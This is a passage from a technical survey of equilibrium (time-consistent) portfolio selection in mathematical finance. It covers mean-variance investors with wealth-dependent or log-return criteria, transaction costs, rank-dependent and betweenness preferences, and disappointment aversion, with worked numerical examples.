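Björk, Murgoci and Zhou responded to the first objection in 2014 by letting risk aversion depend on wealth. Their argument concerns units. The mean is in dollars and the variance in dollars squared, so γ must be a number per dollar. The simplest choice is to divide a constant by current wealth, which makes γ equal to 2/x, for example. In equilibrium the investor then holds a fraction c(t) of her wealth in the stock, where c(t) solves

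c(t) = (θ/(γσ)) [e^(−∫(μc + σ²c²)) + γe^(−∫σ²c²) − γ].

Here γ is the constant, and the integrals run from t to T. The fraction at each date depends on the fractions later selves choose, so one solves the equation backward from c = θ/(γσ) at the horizon T.

The next table gives this solution and two others for γ = 2/x in the running market. The open-loop investor's fraction is 1/(1 + 0.08(T − t)).

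| Years left | Equilibrium, later selves react to wealth | Open-loop equilibrium in amounts of money | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 56% | 495% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% | 223% |
| 1 | 83% | 93% | 117% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both equilibrium investors buy more stock as the horizon approaches because, as in the two-year example, money gained early will be at risk later. Financial advisers usually recommend the opposite.

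Making risk aversion depend on wealth gives a strategy that looks more natural, but it also increases the loss from being unable to commit. An investor with wealth x = 100 and γ = 2/x ranks gambles today exactly as an investor with a constant γ of 0.02 does. Yet the equilibrium strategy is worth only 21 more than cash to her, compared with 40 more for the constant-γ investor. Both would like their later selves to hold less stock after gains. With constant γ the later selves hold the same amount, and with γ = 2/x they hold more, since gains make them more tolerant of risk.

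Chen and Zhou prove that the naive investor puts a strictly larger fraction of her wealth in the stock than the equilibrium investor at every date before the horizon. They prove the same when the investor minimizes variance subject to a target for expected final wealth that is proportional to her current wealth. In the example, the naive investor's first plan would give an average final wealth of 298. Because she keeps replanning, she actually averages 722, with a standard deviation of about 3,060. A precommitted plan could reach the same average with a standard deviation of 313.

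Dividing by wealth also makes the investor like variance when her wealth is negative. Wang, Jin and Wei (2021), in *Mean-variance portfolio selection with non-negative state-dependent risk aversion*, avoid this by making risk tolerance, the reciprocal of γ, a non-negative function of wealth that need not be linear. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for an open-loop equilibrium to exist and be unique. The condition covers functions that rise and then fall, so an investor may become more cautious once she is rich enough.

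### Mean and variance of log returns

Another way to make the holding grow with wealth is to change what the mean and the variance measure. In 2021 Dai, Jin and colleagues proposed that the investor should maximize

E_t[log(X(T)/X(t))] − (γ/2) Var_t[log(X(T)/X(t))].

Log returns have no units, so γ is a plain number and no longer has to depend on wealth. Current wealth is known at time t and only shifts the objective by a constant, so the objective still represents a preference over the distribution of final wealth.

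The version of the first-order condition for fractions of wealth gives the equilibrium at once. Multiplying final wealth by its marginal local utility gives

X(T)ξ = 1 − γ(log X(T) − E_t[log X(T)]),

which has mean 1. If the fraction π depends only on time, its loading is −γσπ. The condition becomes θ − σπ − γσπ = 0, so

π = θ/((1 + γ)σ).

This is the Merton strategy for relative risk aversion 1 + γ. With γ = 1 the investor keeps all her wealth in the stock. Her local utility function is not concave for very high outcomes, so the verification theorem that requires concavity does not apply. One can still check the deviations directly. Changing the fraction of wealth in the stock by φ for a short time changes the objective by −(1 + γ)σ²φ²/2 per year, which is never positive.

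Dai and his co-authors present their model as a return to conventional wisdom, in which richer people invest more money in stocks, people with longer horizons invest a larger share of their wealth in stocks, and long-term investors don't short a major index if its expected return exceeds the interest rate. The second result depends on a market that changes over time, since the share is the same at every horizon in the running market. Dominance is still a problem, but a smaller one. An investor with γ = 1 who keeps everything in the stock for ten years would value extra money negatively in scenarios with a combined probability of 6%, compared with 21% for the investor with a constant γ in money.

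Cao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets*, replace the mean log return by an expected utility, with U(r) = −e^(−ζr)/ζ for a log return r and a constant ζ > 0. The investor then has two sources of caution, the curvature of U and the penalty on variance. When the drift and volatility are constant, the same calculation as before gives

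π(t) = θm(t) / (σ[(1 + ζ)m(t) + γ]),

where m(t) is the expected value of e^(−ζr) over the remaining period. At the horizon m is 1. With more time left, the expected growth of wealth usually makes m smaller, so the variance penalty weighs more heavily relative to utility. For ζ = γ = 1 in the running market, the fraction in the stock is 59% with ten years left and rises to 67%.

Cao and colleagues study a market in which a second source of randomness, whose correlation with the stock is ρ, drives the stock's drift and volatility. The equilibrium strategy comes from two backward stochastic differential equations that depend on each other and contain squared terms, and no general theorem guarantees that they have a solution. Cao and colleagues prove that a solution exists if ρ = 0 or if the investor may trade only within fixed limits. For other values of ρ, they use the structure of the solution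 for ρ = 0 to build a strategy that is an equilibrium up to an error of order ρ².

In their numerical examples, the fraction in the stock rises slightly towards the horizon when ρ = 0, as in the calculation above, and falls when ρ is negative. A negative ρ can make stocks more suitable for long horizons, because a fall in the price then tends to come with better investment prospects. The log-return criterion alone therefore does not justify advice to hold less stock as the horizon approaches.

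### Transaction costs and long horizons

All these strategies assume that trading is free. An investor who keeps exactly 200 in the stock has to sell a little after every rise and buy a little after every fall, and with continuous trading even a small proportional cost would ruin her. She must instead let her holding drift and trade only when it has moved too far.

*Continuous-Time Markowitz's Model with Transaction Costs* (2009) solves the mean-variance problem with transaction costs for a precommitted investor. She trades only when the ratio of stock to cash reaches an upper or a lower boundary, and both boundaries change with time. After a critical date she buys no more stock, because it would not have time to earn back the cost of trading it. If each trade costs 1% and the stock's drift is 8%, for example, earning back the cost of buying and selling takes about three months. These results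 are close to what investors do in practice.

In a 2026 seminar talk, Jin reported that the mean-variance criterion can give reasonable equilibrium strategies without transaction costs but less plausible ones when there are costs and the horizon is long. Jin concluded that one should be cautious about applying the game between successive selves to long horizons. The talk, *Dynamic Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs*, shares its title with a 2024 paper by Min Dai, Yanwei Jia and Hanqing Jin.

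An extreme case suggests one possible reason. Suppose that trading is so expensive that the investor can buy stock only at the start and must hold it until the horizon. The best amount, ignoring the cost itself, is

(e^(μT) − 1) / (γe^(2μT)(e^(σ²T) − 1)).

In the running market this is 1.74/γ for a one-year horizon, 0.50/γ for ten years and 0.04/γ for thirty. An investor with a thirty-year horizon would buy almost no stock, because the variance of a holding she cannot trim grows much faster with the horizon than its mean. This example has only one decision and therefore no game, so part of the problem may come from the mean-variance criterion itself. A game can add to the problem, because an earlier self's purchase constrains later selves, who would have to pay to undo it.

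Costs do not always have drastic effects. Yam, Bensoussan and colleagues consider an investor whose own orders move the price against her. In equilibrium she trades gradually towards a target portfolio. When the price impact is small, this target is, to a first approximation, the equilibrium portfolio without price impact. In their numerical examples the target is more conservative than that portfolio.

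Proportional costs also make equilibrium harder to define. The investor trades in bursts at the boundaries, so her strategy no longer has a rate that a deviation could change for a short time. Liang, Luo and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibrium for regular-singular control under mean-variance criterion*, describe such a strategy by dividing all possible situations into those in which she waits and those in which she acts. In their definition, a deviation may begin with a sudden adjustment but must then proceed at a limited rate. They apply this definition to an insurer that buys reinsurance, and note that Dai, Jia and Jin define equilibrium differently.

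## Rank-dependent investors

The shortcut that solves the mean-variance case fails under rank-dependent utility, because each self distorts probabilities as seen from her own date, and the forecasts of successive selves no longer respond to news in the same way. Hu and colleagues therefore started from a guess about final wealth and proved directly that it gives an equilibrium, even for the inverse-S weighting that the general verification theorem does not cover.

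### Final wealth of the Merton form

Hu and colleagues assume a complete market in which drift and volatility may change over time but not randomly. The utility function u must be defined for all levels of wealth, including negative ones, and marginal utility must fall from infinity to zero as wealth rises. Exponential utility meets these conditions, but power utility does not. The weighting function w(t, p) may depend on the date t.

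An expected-utility investor ends with a marginal utility proportional to exp(−θW(T)). Hu and colleagues conjecture that the rank-dependent investor ends with wealth of the same form, except that a scaling function λ(t) multiplies the market price of risk:

u′(X(T)) = constant × exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t)θ dW(t)).

At time t, the part of the exponent that the investor does not yet know is normal with variance

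Λ(t) = ∫ₜᵀ λ(s)²θ² ds.

Let ζ be a standard normal variable that is large when the stock does badly from t onward. Then u′(X(T)) is a known constant times e^(√Λ ζ), and the probability of finishing above a given outcome is N(ζ), where N is the normal distribution function. The marginal local utility ξ is u′ times the slope w′ of the weighting function at that probability. Its average is therefore proportional to h(t, √Λ(t)), where

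h(t, x) = E[w′(t, N(ζ)) e^(xζ)].

The function h contains everything about the weighting that matters for the equilibrium. Without weighting w′ is 1 and h is e^(x²/2).

The first-order condition requires θE_t[ξ] to offset the stock-risk loading of the forecast of ξ. Because ζ is normal, that loading is −λθh′(√Λ)/√Λ in the same units, where h′ is the derivative of h in x. Setting θh equal to λθh′/√Λ gives

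λ(t) = √Λ(t) h(t, √Λ(t)) / h′(t, √Λ(t)).

Since Λ falls at the rate λ²θ², this is a differential equation for Λ alone:

Λ′(t) = −θ² [h(t, √Λ)/h′(t, √Λ)]² Λ, with Λ(T) = 0.

Without probability weighting, h′/h equals x, so λ is 1 and the strategy reduces to Merton's. The utility function u does not appear in the equation. An investor with any permitted u behaves like an expected-utility investor with the same u in a market where the price of risk is λθ.

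### The gain from a short deviation

Hu and colleagues derive the equation without local utility functions. They let the investor add an amount k to her stock holding for a short time ε, and later selves do not react. They calculate how the deviation changes the probability of finishing above each level of wealth, multiply each change by w′ at that probability, and add up over all levels of utility. As ε shrinks, the gain per year is at most

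θσkB − ½σ²k²A,

where A and B are integrals that depend on the candidate strategy and on t, but not on k. As in the general derivation, the linear term has to vanish. So B must be zero, which is the equation for Λ, and A must not be negative.

The condition on A replaces the concavity condition in the general theorem. It holds when w is convex. An inverse-S weighting function makes the investor locally risk-seeking among the best outcomes and locally risk-averse among the worst, so A has a negative part and a positive one. Hu and colleagues show that the positive part outweighs the negative part under two assumptions. The first is prudence, u‴ ≥ 0, which means marginal utility changes fastest at low wealth, where the investor is locally risk-averse. The second is h′(t, 0) ≥ 0, which depends only on the weighting function.

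### A weighting that halves the price of risk

Hu and colleagues work out one weighting function completely:

w(p) = N(N⁻¹(p)/√2).

The weighting function has an inverse-S shape and resembles the Tversky–Kahneman function at the ends. It gives a weight of 5.0% to a 1% chance of the best prize, and the same weight to the worst 1% of a gamble's outcomes. Unlike the Tversky–Kahneman function, it is symmetric, so an even chance gets a weight of 0.5.

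For this function, h is exp(x²), so h′/h = 2x and λ is 1/2 at every date. In the running market, Λ(t) is 0.04 times the number of years left. With exponential utility and absolute risk aversion 1, the investor holds 1 unit of money in the stock, while the Merton investor holds 2.

Final wealth is normal when the investor holds a fixed amount of stock. The weighting then leaves the mean unchanged and doubles the variance, so her certainty equivalent is the mean minus the whole unweighted variance, instead of the mean minus half of it. Over ten years, a holding of 1 adds 0.8 to the mean and 0.4 to the unweighted variance, so it is worth 0.4 more than cash. The Merton holding of 2 adds 1.6 to each, so it is no better than cash. For constant holdings, she is in effect a mean-variance investor with γ = 2, whose equilibrium holding of 2/γ is also 1.

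### When weighting reduces the stake

Hu and colleagues prove that λ(t) is below 1 exactly when the function

H(t, x) = E[w′(t, N(ζ + x))]

is increasing in x at x = √Λ(t). A larger x moves the average towards bad outcomes, so the condition asks whether the weighting puts more emphasis on them as they become more likely. If w is strictly convex, it always does.

They leave the general inverse-S case to others, but their own assumptions are enough to settle it. The derivative of H is an average of the slope of w′(N(y)) with respect to y. That slope is negative for good outcomes and positive for bad ones, and a larger x shifts the average towards the bad ones. They assume that the derivative at x = 0, which is h′(t, 0), is not negative, so the derivative must be positive for every x above zero. In every case that their existence theorem covers, except when there is no probability weighting,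 the investor therefore takes less risk than her expected-utility counterpart, even though she overweights very good outcomes.

### The last months before the horizon

The quantity h′(t, 0), denoted c(t), is the amount that an investor with linear utility would pay to avoid a normal bet with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The amount an expected-utility investor would pay to avoid a small bet is proportional to its variance, so it vanishes faster than the standard deviation. When c(t) is positive, the amount an investor would pay is instead proportional to the standard deviation, however small the bet.

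For the Tversky–Kahneman function with δ = 0.61, c is 0.264. A stock held for τ years has an expected return of θ√τ per unit of standard deviation, or 0.4√τ in the running example. That exceeds 0.264 only if τ is more than about 0.44 years, so even an investor with linear utility prefers cash when less than five months remain.

This is why the last stretch decides everything. The differential equation starts from Λ = 0 at the horizon, where it is singular, because h′(t, √Λ) may also be zero there. Hu and colleagues prove that a positive solution exists if, among other things,

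c(t) / (θ√(T − t))

stays below 1 as t approaches T. In other words, the cost of a small bet must eventually be less than the reward for holding stock until the end. They trap the solution near the horizon between two straight lines and then extend it back to time 0. With a constant positive c the ratio goes to infinity, and the proof fails.

They therefore make the Tversky–Kahneman weighting disappear by the horizon. Its parameter δ depends on time and reaches 1 at the horizon fast enough that (1 − δ(t))/√(T − t) goes to zero. If δ rises linearly from 0.61 to 1 over ten years, for example, a 1% chance of the best prize has a weight of 5.5% at the start and 1.2% with a year to go. The condition is stricter than necessary, since c is roughly 0.9(1 − δ)² when δ is close to 1.

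Hu and colleagues cite empirical and psychological work to defend time-varying weights. That work supports weights that change, but not weights that vanish on the date when a particular investor's horizon ends. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their weighting function from gambles with no stated delay, for which the fading version predicts no distortion.

Hu and colleagues also believe that the difficulty arises only in continuous time, because in discrete time the last period has a definite length. That length can determine whether an investor holds any stock. Suppose an investor has logarithmic utility and a constant δ = 0.61. If she sets the fraction of her wealth in the stock once a year, she chooses 68% in the last year. If she sets it once a month, she chooses zero in the last month and, by the same calculation, in every earlier month.

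Shi, Cui and Li, in *Discrete-time behavioral portfolio selection under cumulative prospect theory*, work with separate periods instead of taking a continuous-time limit. Their utility function is S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses. Two of their three models have no probability weighting and are time-consistent. The third has a single risky asset and adds an inverse-S weighting function. Liang and Yuan left the continuous-time equilibrium for S-shaped utility with probability weighting to future research.

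### Weighting that does not change with time

Wei, Xia and Zhao (2024), in *Time-Consistent Portfolio Selection for Rank-Dependent Utilities in an Incomplete Market*, study constant relative risk aversion, which Hu and colleagues exclude. They look for equilibria in which the fraction of wealth in the stock depends only on time, and which are strict, meaning that a short enough deviation never benefits the investor. The published version, *Time-Consistent Portfolio Selection for Rank-Dependent Utilities in a Constrained Market*, restricts the investor to a closed convex set of strategies, which can represent bans on borrowing and short selling.

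For a constant weighting function, the sign of c decides which equilibria exist:

| Sign of c = h′(0) | Equilibria of this kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | none | functions that make small fair bets attractive |
| Positive | only zero investment | Tversky–Kahneman, convex functions |
| Zero | one with stock, or none | N(N⁻¹(p)/√2) |

Logarithmic utility shows why with little algebra. If the fraction invested depends only on time, the logarithm of final wealth is normal. Write M for its mean and V for its variance. Rank-dependent utility is then M − c√V, whatever the shape of the weighting function. Suppose that later selves will contribute a variance V to log wealth. A self who holds the fraction k for a short time adds, per year,

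μk − ½σ²k²(1 + c/√V),

and her best choice is

k = (θ/σ) × √V/(√V + c).

If c is positive, extra variance carries a large penalty when V is small, as it is near the horizon. Each self then holds so little that V never rises above zero, and the investor stays in cash. If c is negative, the expression in brackets turns negative near the horizon, where a larger stake is always better, so no best choice exists. If c is zero, neither problem arises.

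Constant Tversky–Kahneman weighting belongs in the positive row for every δ below 1. Hu and colleagues prove in an appendix that the weighting function is always steeper at a probability p above one half than at 1 − p. It therefore gives more weight to bad outcomes than to equally extreme good ones, which makes c positive.

If the log investor with δ = 0.61 could commit to a constant fraction for ten years, she would put 158% of her wealth in the stock, and starting with 100 would be worth as much to her as a sure 165 at the end. In the only equilibrium of this kind, she holds only cash and ends with 100.

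In the zero row, the weighting function N(N⁻¹(p)/√2) doubles the variance of log wealth. With relative risk aversion R, the equilibrium fraction is θ/((2R − 1)σ). For R = 2 this is two thirds, compared with 100% for the Merton investor. It stays above one half because volatility also reduces compound growth, and the weighting does not change that effect. If R is one half or less, the investor always wants a larger stake, so no equilibrium exists.

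### Weighting that changes with time

When the weighting may vary, Wei, Xia and Zhao find that there can be infinitely many equilibria in which the investor holds stock. The equation of Hu and colleagues shows why. Suppose c(t) is positive at every date before the horizon and the equation has a positive solution. Then Λ = 0 is also a solution. Any path of the equation that starts between these two at time 0 stays between them, because paths cannot cross before the horizon. Both solutions end at zero, so the new path does too, which makes it another solution.

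The fading Tversky–Kahneman function satisfies these conditions. The solution obtained in Hu and colleagues' existence proof therefore belongs to an infinite family, and every solution in the family gives an equilibrium when utility is exponential. Hu and colleagues warned that their results do not rule out equilibria of a different form, but the other equilibria in this family have the form they conjectured. For constant relative risk aversion, Wei, Xia and Zhao identify the largest solution of the corresponding equation and use it to describe all the positive solutions.

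The family of equilibria has an explicit form for the weighting function w(p) = N(N⁻¹(p) − c(t)), which He and colleagues studied, with c(t) = 0.2√(T − t) as in the earlier example. The next table shows the fraction of wealth a log investor holds in the stock at each date in three of these equilibria.

| Years left | Largest equilibrium | An equilibrium in between | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
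| 5 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Sure amount that 100 is worth at the start | 122 | 109 | 100 |

This investor has no self-control problem, because the weighting that He and colleagues built keeps one strategy optimal throughout. For log utility, that strategy is the 100% in the first column. Every self would choose it if she could also choose for the others. The equilibria below it persist because each self acts on what she expects the others to do. Extra variance hurts her little if later selves will take plenty of risk anyway, but much more if they will not. A self who expects her successors to hold cash does best to hold cash, and her successors reason the same way.

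A sophisticated investor can thus do worse than a naive one simply because she is pessimistic about her own future choices. The naive investor replans at every moment, finds the same best plan each time, and keeps 100% in the stock.

### Choosing among the equilibria

Wei, Xia and Zhao propose selecting the equilibrium with the highest value at time 0. This is close to Strotz's consistent planning. In the table, this rule selects the largest equilibrium, and every later self agrees with the choice.

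The selves need not agree. For example, the weighting could stay the same for the last nine years but be harsher in the first, with c = 1.5, so that an even chance has a weight of only 7%. At time 0 the investor then fears bad outcomes so much that she values 100 invested under the largest equilibrium at 71. She also values the smaller equilibria with stock at less than 100, so the rule selects cash. A year later, under the milder weighting, 100 is worth 120 to her if she puts it all in the stock and 100 if she keeps it in cash. If she applies the rule again then, she abandons the equilibrium it selected at the start.

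The rule therefore brings commitment back, though in a weaker form than a binding plan. Once all the selves expect one another to hold cash, none of them gains by buying stock on her own for a short time, so the first self doesn't need to bind them. But she does need her successors to keep treating her selection as settled, even though all of them would be better off settling on another equilibrium. Nothing in the definition of equilibrium gives them a reason to do so, and they apply their own preferences to every other question.

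A stronger rule would accept only equilibria that no later self would want to replace with another. In the table, the largest equilibrium passes this test. In the example with the fearful first year, every self from the second year on would again choose the largest equilibrium, but the first self would rather hold cash than follow it. She has no better option that later selves would follow. Selling her stock for the first year does not help much, because most of the risk she fears comes in the nine years that later selves control.

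### Extra weight on the best and the worst outcome

All these results depend on how the weighting function behaves at very small bets. *Dynamic Portfolio Selection and Asset Pricing Under Neo-Additive Probability Weighting* studies a different kind of function, a straight line between 0 and 1 that jumps at the two ends, and solves for the precommitted, the naive and the sophisticated investor. With this function, the value of a gamble is a weighted sum of its expected utility, the utility of its best outcome and the utility of its worst.

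The effect appears in the two-year market where the stock rises by 28% or falls by 12% each year. Suppose an investor with linear utility can hold either 100 or nothing in the stock each year. She gives a weight of 0.5 to the worst outcome, 0.05 to the best and 0.45 to the mean.

| Plan | Possible results | Value relative to cash |
|---|---|---|
| Hold stock in year one only | 28, −12 | −1.0 |
| Hold stock in both years | 56, 16, −24 | −2.0 |
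| Hold stock, sell after a loss | 56, 16, −12 | 2.2 |
| Hold stock, sell after a gain | 28, 16, −24 | −5.2 |

The best plan is to buy and then sell after a loss. Selling keeps the worst result at −12, and the chance of a second gain raises the mean and the best result without lowering the worst. The precommitted investor in the study also follows a "loss-exit strategy" (the abstract's term), which gives final wealth a long right tail. Heimer and colleagues' traders made similar plans.

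In the example, the investor doesn't follow the plan after a gain. At the start of year two she faces a single year with results of 28 or −12, which she values at −1.0, so she sells. The sophisticated investor foresees this and knows that buying in year one amounts to the first plan in the table, so she stays out of the market. The naive investor buys because she expects to carry out the best plan, but she sells after the first year whatever happens and so ends up following a plan worth −1.0. The study likewise finds that the sophisticated investor is less willing to take part in the stock market than the other two.

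The study also examines prices when one such investor represents the whole market and must hold all the stock. If she is precommitted, returns tend to reverse, and the stock starts at a lower price than it does with a naive or sophisticated representative investor. The lower price is surprising because the sophisticated investor is the most reluctant to buy, but the precommitted investor's exit plan probably explains both results. After a loss she wants to sell, but there is no one to buy, so the price must fall until the expected return is high enough for her to keep the stock. Poor returns are then followed by good ones. The risk of this deeper fall also reduces what she will pay for the stock at the start.

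## Betweenness and weighted-utility investors

A rank-dependent investor's equilibrium depends on how her weighting function treats very small bets. A betweenness investor avoids this difficulty if F is smooth. Liang, Xia and Yuan found her equilibrium strategy in closed form for a market with non-random drift and volatility. It has the same form as Merton's, except that her effective risk aversion can change with the time left.

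### One equation for the remaining risk

The investor's certainty equivalent g solves E[F(X/g)] = 0, and the local utility function derived earlier measures how g responds to a small change in the distribution. Take F(x) = √x − 1/√x and an even gamble between 50 and 150. Mixing in a 1% chance of 200 raises g by 0.722, close to the 0.719 estimated from the local utility function.

Suppose the fraction π of wealth in the stock depends only on time. Seen from time t, the logarithm of final wealth X is then normal, and its variance A(t) is the integral of σ²π² from t to T. Let H(y) be the certainty equivalent of a lognormal gamble with median 1 and log variance y. Multiplying every outcome by a positive constant multiplies the certainty equivalent g by the same constant, so at time t the investor's g is H(A(t)) times the median of X. Her present wealth and the stock's drift therefore cancel in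 the ratio X/g, and its distribution depends only on A(t).

This simplifies the first-order condition for fractions of wealth,

[θ − σπ(t)] E_t[X(T)ξ] + Z(t) = 0.

Here X(T)ξ is proportional to XF′(X/g), where X is final wealth. To find its loading Z, one holds g at today's value and lets stock news move X in proportion to σπ. In the same units, Z is σπ times the average of XF′(X/g) + (X²/g)F″(X/g). The first of these terms cancels the −σπ in the bracket, which leaves

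σπ(t) = θ G(A(t)), where G = E[XF′(X/g)] / E[−(X²/g)F″(X/g)].

G is the investor's effective risk tolerance. Its reciprocal is the average relative risk aversion of F over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability times XF′(X/g). For a power utility function with relative risk aversion R, G is 1/R and the formula gives the Merton strategy.

Since A falls at the rate σ²π², it must satisfy

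A′ = −θ²G(A)², with A(T) = 0.

One can solve this equation by putting everything that contains A on one side:

∫₀^A(t) dy/G(y)² = θ²(T − t).

The left side depends only on the preference. The market enters through θ²(T − t), so an investor with ten years left and θ = 0.4 has the same effective tolerance as one with forty years left and θ = 0.2. A solution exists for the whole period if the integral over all positive y exceeds θ²T. Otherwise G grows so fast with A that A, solved backward from T, becomes infinite before time 0 is reached.

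### Two risk aversions in one preference

An equal mixture of power utilities with relative risk aversion 2 and 6 shows the equation at work. The function is

F(x) = ½(1 − 1/x) + ½(1 − x⁻⁵)/5,

with each component scaled to have slope 1 at x = 1. H then solves

5He^(y/2) + H⁵e^(25y/2) = 6,

and 1/G is a weighted average of 2 and 6, with weights proportional to He^(y/2) and H⁵e^(25y/2). At y = 0 both weights are equal, so effective risk aversion is 4 and the stock share is θ/(4σ), or 50%. The next table gives the solution for the running market.

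| Years left | Standard deviation of log final wealth | Weight on risk aversion 6 | Effective risk aversion | Stock share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.48 | 75% | 5.0 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 62% | 4.5 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 57% | 4.3 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 51% | 4.1 | 49% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 50% |

A power utility function has the same relative risk aversion at every outcome, so the spread of outcomes does not affect the average. The mixed F has a relative risk aversion of about 5.8 at half the certainty equivalent and about 2.2 at twice it. A longer horizon spreads the outcomes, and the average gives more weight to the bad ones, where the investor is most cautious. The share therefore rises as the final date approaches. It does not depend on her wealth, because she compares every outcome with g, which grows with her wealth.

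The effective tolerance at the final date is 1/4, the reciprocal of the components' average risk aversion. This is closer to the cautious component's tolerance of 1/6 than to the other's 1/2. The average of the two tolerances would be 1/3. If each component managed half of her money, they would invest 100% and 33% of their halves, or 67% of the total. With more time left, her tolerance falls towards 1/6.

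She loses little by being unable to commit. With initial wealth of 100 and ten years left, she values the equilibrium at a sure 120.7 and the best binding plan at 121.4. Under the binding plan she would start with 47% in the stock, then hold a larger share after gains and a smaller one after losses, because her first self applies the lower risk aversion to outcomes far above her original certainty equivalent. Her later selves don't follow this plan because their certainty equivalents have moved with their wealth. The mean-variance investor with γ = 0.01, who loses 118 on the same initial wealth by being unable to commit, would want her later selves to sell after gains instead.

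Sascha Desmettre and Mogens Steffensen combined several risk aversions differently, for an investor who is uncertain about her own. She computes a certainty equivalent for each risk aversion and maximises the average. With risk aversions 2 and 6, she also holds 50% at the final date, but by the same first-order reasoning she holds about 53% with ten years left. An average of certainty equivalents gives more weight to the larger one, and a longer horizon widens the gap between them, so the lower risk aversion gains influence. In the betweenness equation, by contrast, outcomes well below g count most, which gives the higher risk aversion more influence.

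### Amounts of money

The same steps work when the decision variable is an amount of money and g solves E[F(X − g)] = 0. Final wealth is then normal, A is its variance, and H(y) is the certainty equivalent of a normal gamble with mean zero and variance y. The tolerance becomes

G = E[F′(X − g)] / E[−F″(X − g)],

which is also an amount of money. The equation for A and its solution are unchanged, and the investor holds θG(A)/σ in the stock whatever her wealth.

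For comparison, suppose an investor's utility is a mixture of two exponential utilities with absolute risk aversion 0.02 and 0.06, again with equal slopes at zero. At the final date G is 25 and she holds 50. Ten years earlier she holds about 43. An investor with a single exponential utility would hold the same amount at both dates.

### Portfolio limits and dearer borrowing

Liang, Xia and Zhang extended the solution for fractions of wealth to an investor who may choose only from a closed convex set of portfolios. At each date she holds the permitted portfolio nearest to the one given by θG(A), where the distance between two portfolios is the volatility of the difference between their returns. With one stock, if the share given by θG(A) is beyond a limit, she holds the share at that limit. With several stocks, a limit on one generally changes her holdings of the others, because their returns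 are correlated.

A limit on the stock holding also affects dates when the investor would have stayed below it anyway. Suppose the investor with risk aversions 2 and 6 may hold at most 45% in the stock. Without the limit, she would hold 44.7% with ten years left and more than 45% later. The limit reduces what her later selves hold, so there is less risk ahead and her effective tolerance is higher. She therefore holds the full 45% from the start.

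Liang, Xia and Zhang also allow the interest rate on loans to be higher than the rate on savings. The investor then works out one stock share using the savings rate and another using the loan rate:

- If the share based on the savings rate is at most 100%, she holds that share and does not borrow.
- If the share based on the loan rate is at least 100%, she holds that share and borrows the rest.
- Otherwise she puts exactly all her wealth in the stock.

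The investor with F(x) = √x − 1/√x has a tolerance of 1 at every horizon. She would put 200% of her wealth in the stock if she could borrow at no interest. At a loan rate of 3% she holds 125%, and at 4% or more she doesn't borrow and holds 100%.

In both problems, the solution is the only equilibrium among continuous strategies that depend on time alone, provided that the differential equation for A has a unique solution. With limits on the portfolio, the equation has a unique solution if G varies smoothly enough and A cannot become infinite. The theorem does not cover strategies in which the share responds to wealth, which are the kind the first self would like her successors to follow.

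### Weighted utility in a random market

For the weighted utility with F(x) = √x − 1/√x, g is E[√X]/E[1/√X]. For any lognormal gamble, this ratio equals the median, which is also the certainty equivalent under logarithmic utility. An investor whose later selves all follow a fixed schedule faces only lognormal gambles, so she behaves like a log investor. Liang, Xia and Yuan prove the general version for their family of weighted utilities, in which both averages are of powers of wealth. When the coefficients are known, an investor with any utility in this family invests like an expected-utility investor with some constant relative risk aversion R.

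The two investors have different preferences, however. Starting with 100, both value the strategy of holding 200% as much as a sure 223 after ten years. The log investor can do no better, but the weighted-utility investor could commit to a plan worth about 232.

They also behave differently when the market price of risk changes at random. The weighted-utility investor must then forecast the numerator and the denominator of g separately. Liang, Xia and Yuan take the logarithm of each forecast and remove the part due to present wealth, which leaves two processes that describe the market conditions ahead. Each has a stock-risk loading, Z₁ or Z₂, and the equilibrium strategy is

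σπ(t) = [θ(t) + λ₁Z₁(t) + λ₂Z₂(t)] / R,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are nonnegative and add up to 1. For F(x) = √x − 1/√x, R is 1 and both weights are one half. A log investor would simply hold θ(t)/σ. With little time left and small loadings, the weighted-utility investor adds to σπ about one eighth of the loading of her forecast of future θ². She therefore buys more stock if its rises tend to bring a higher price of risk, and less if they tend to bring a lower one.

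Finding the loadings requires solving two backward stochastic differential equations. Both processes must end at zero, because no market conditions lie ahead at the horizon. The drift of each contains θ², products of θ with the loadings, and squares and products of the two loadings. Because of the squares, the usual existence theorem, which requires the drift to grow at most linearly in the loadings, does not apply. Single equations with squared terms are much better understood, but there is no general theory for pairs. Known results cover systems in which each equation contains the square of its own loading only, or in which the squares enter in a triangular pattern, and these two equations have neither structure.

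Liang, Xia and Yuan overcome this in three steps:

1. The products of θ with the loadings have constant coefficients, which form a two-by-two matrix. In this problem the matrix has a negative determinant and therefore two real eigenvalues. One can combine the two equations into two new ones, each of which contains such a product with its own loading only.
2. A change of probability measure, chosen separately for each new equation, removes that product. Only the squared terms and θ² remain.
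3. Starting from a guess for the loadings, one computes the squared terms, solves the resulting simple equations for new loadings, and repeats. If the loadings are small enough, each round brings any two guesses closer together, so the procedure converges to a single solution.

The third step requires only that the total of θ² over the whole horizon stay close to its forecast at every date. Comparable proofs often assume that θ itself is small, which Liang, Xia and Yuan reject as economically unreasonable because θ is the reward for bearing risk. Under their condition, the price of risk may vary a great deal if the total of θ² is nearly certain. If that total is exactly certain, both loadings are zero and the investor holds θ(t)/(Rσ).

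The theorem gives no simple figure for how uncertain the total may be, and it proves uniqueness only among solutions with small loadings. The example also assumes a single stock and no other source of risk, although the general verification theorem allows multiple stocks and other sources of risk.

### A kink at the certainty equivalent

The explicit solutions assume that F has two continuous derivatives. This excludes Gul's disappointment aversion, because the extra weight β on disappointments puts a kink in F at x = 1. As the final date approaches, the possible outcomes concentrate around the certainty equivalent, where F has its kink.

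Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic portfolio selection under generalized disappointment aversion*, worked out what follows. A small lognormal risk with standard deviation s costs the investor about cs, so the cost is proportional to the standard deviation, as it is under Tversky–Kahneman weighting. Here c is the positive solution of

c(1 + βN(−c)) = βN′(c)

and N is the standard normal distribution function. For β = 1, c is 0.276.

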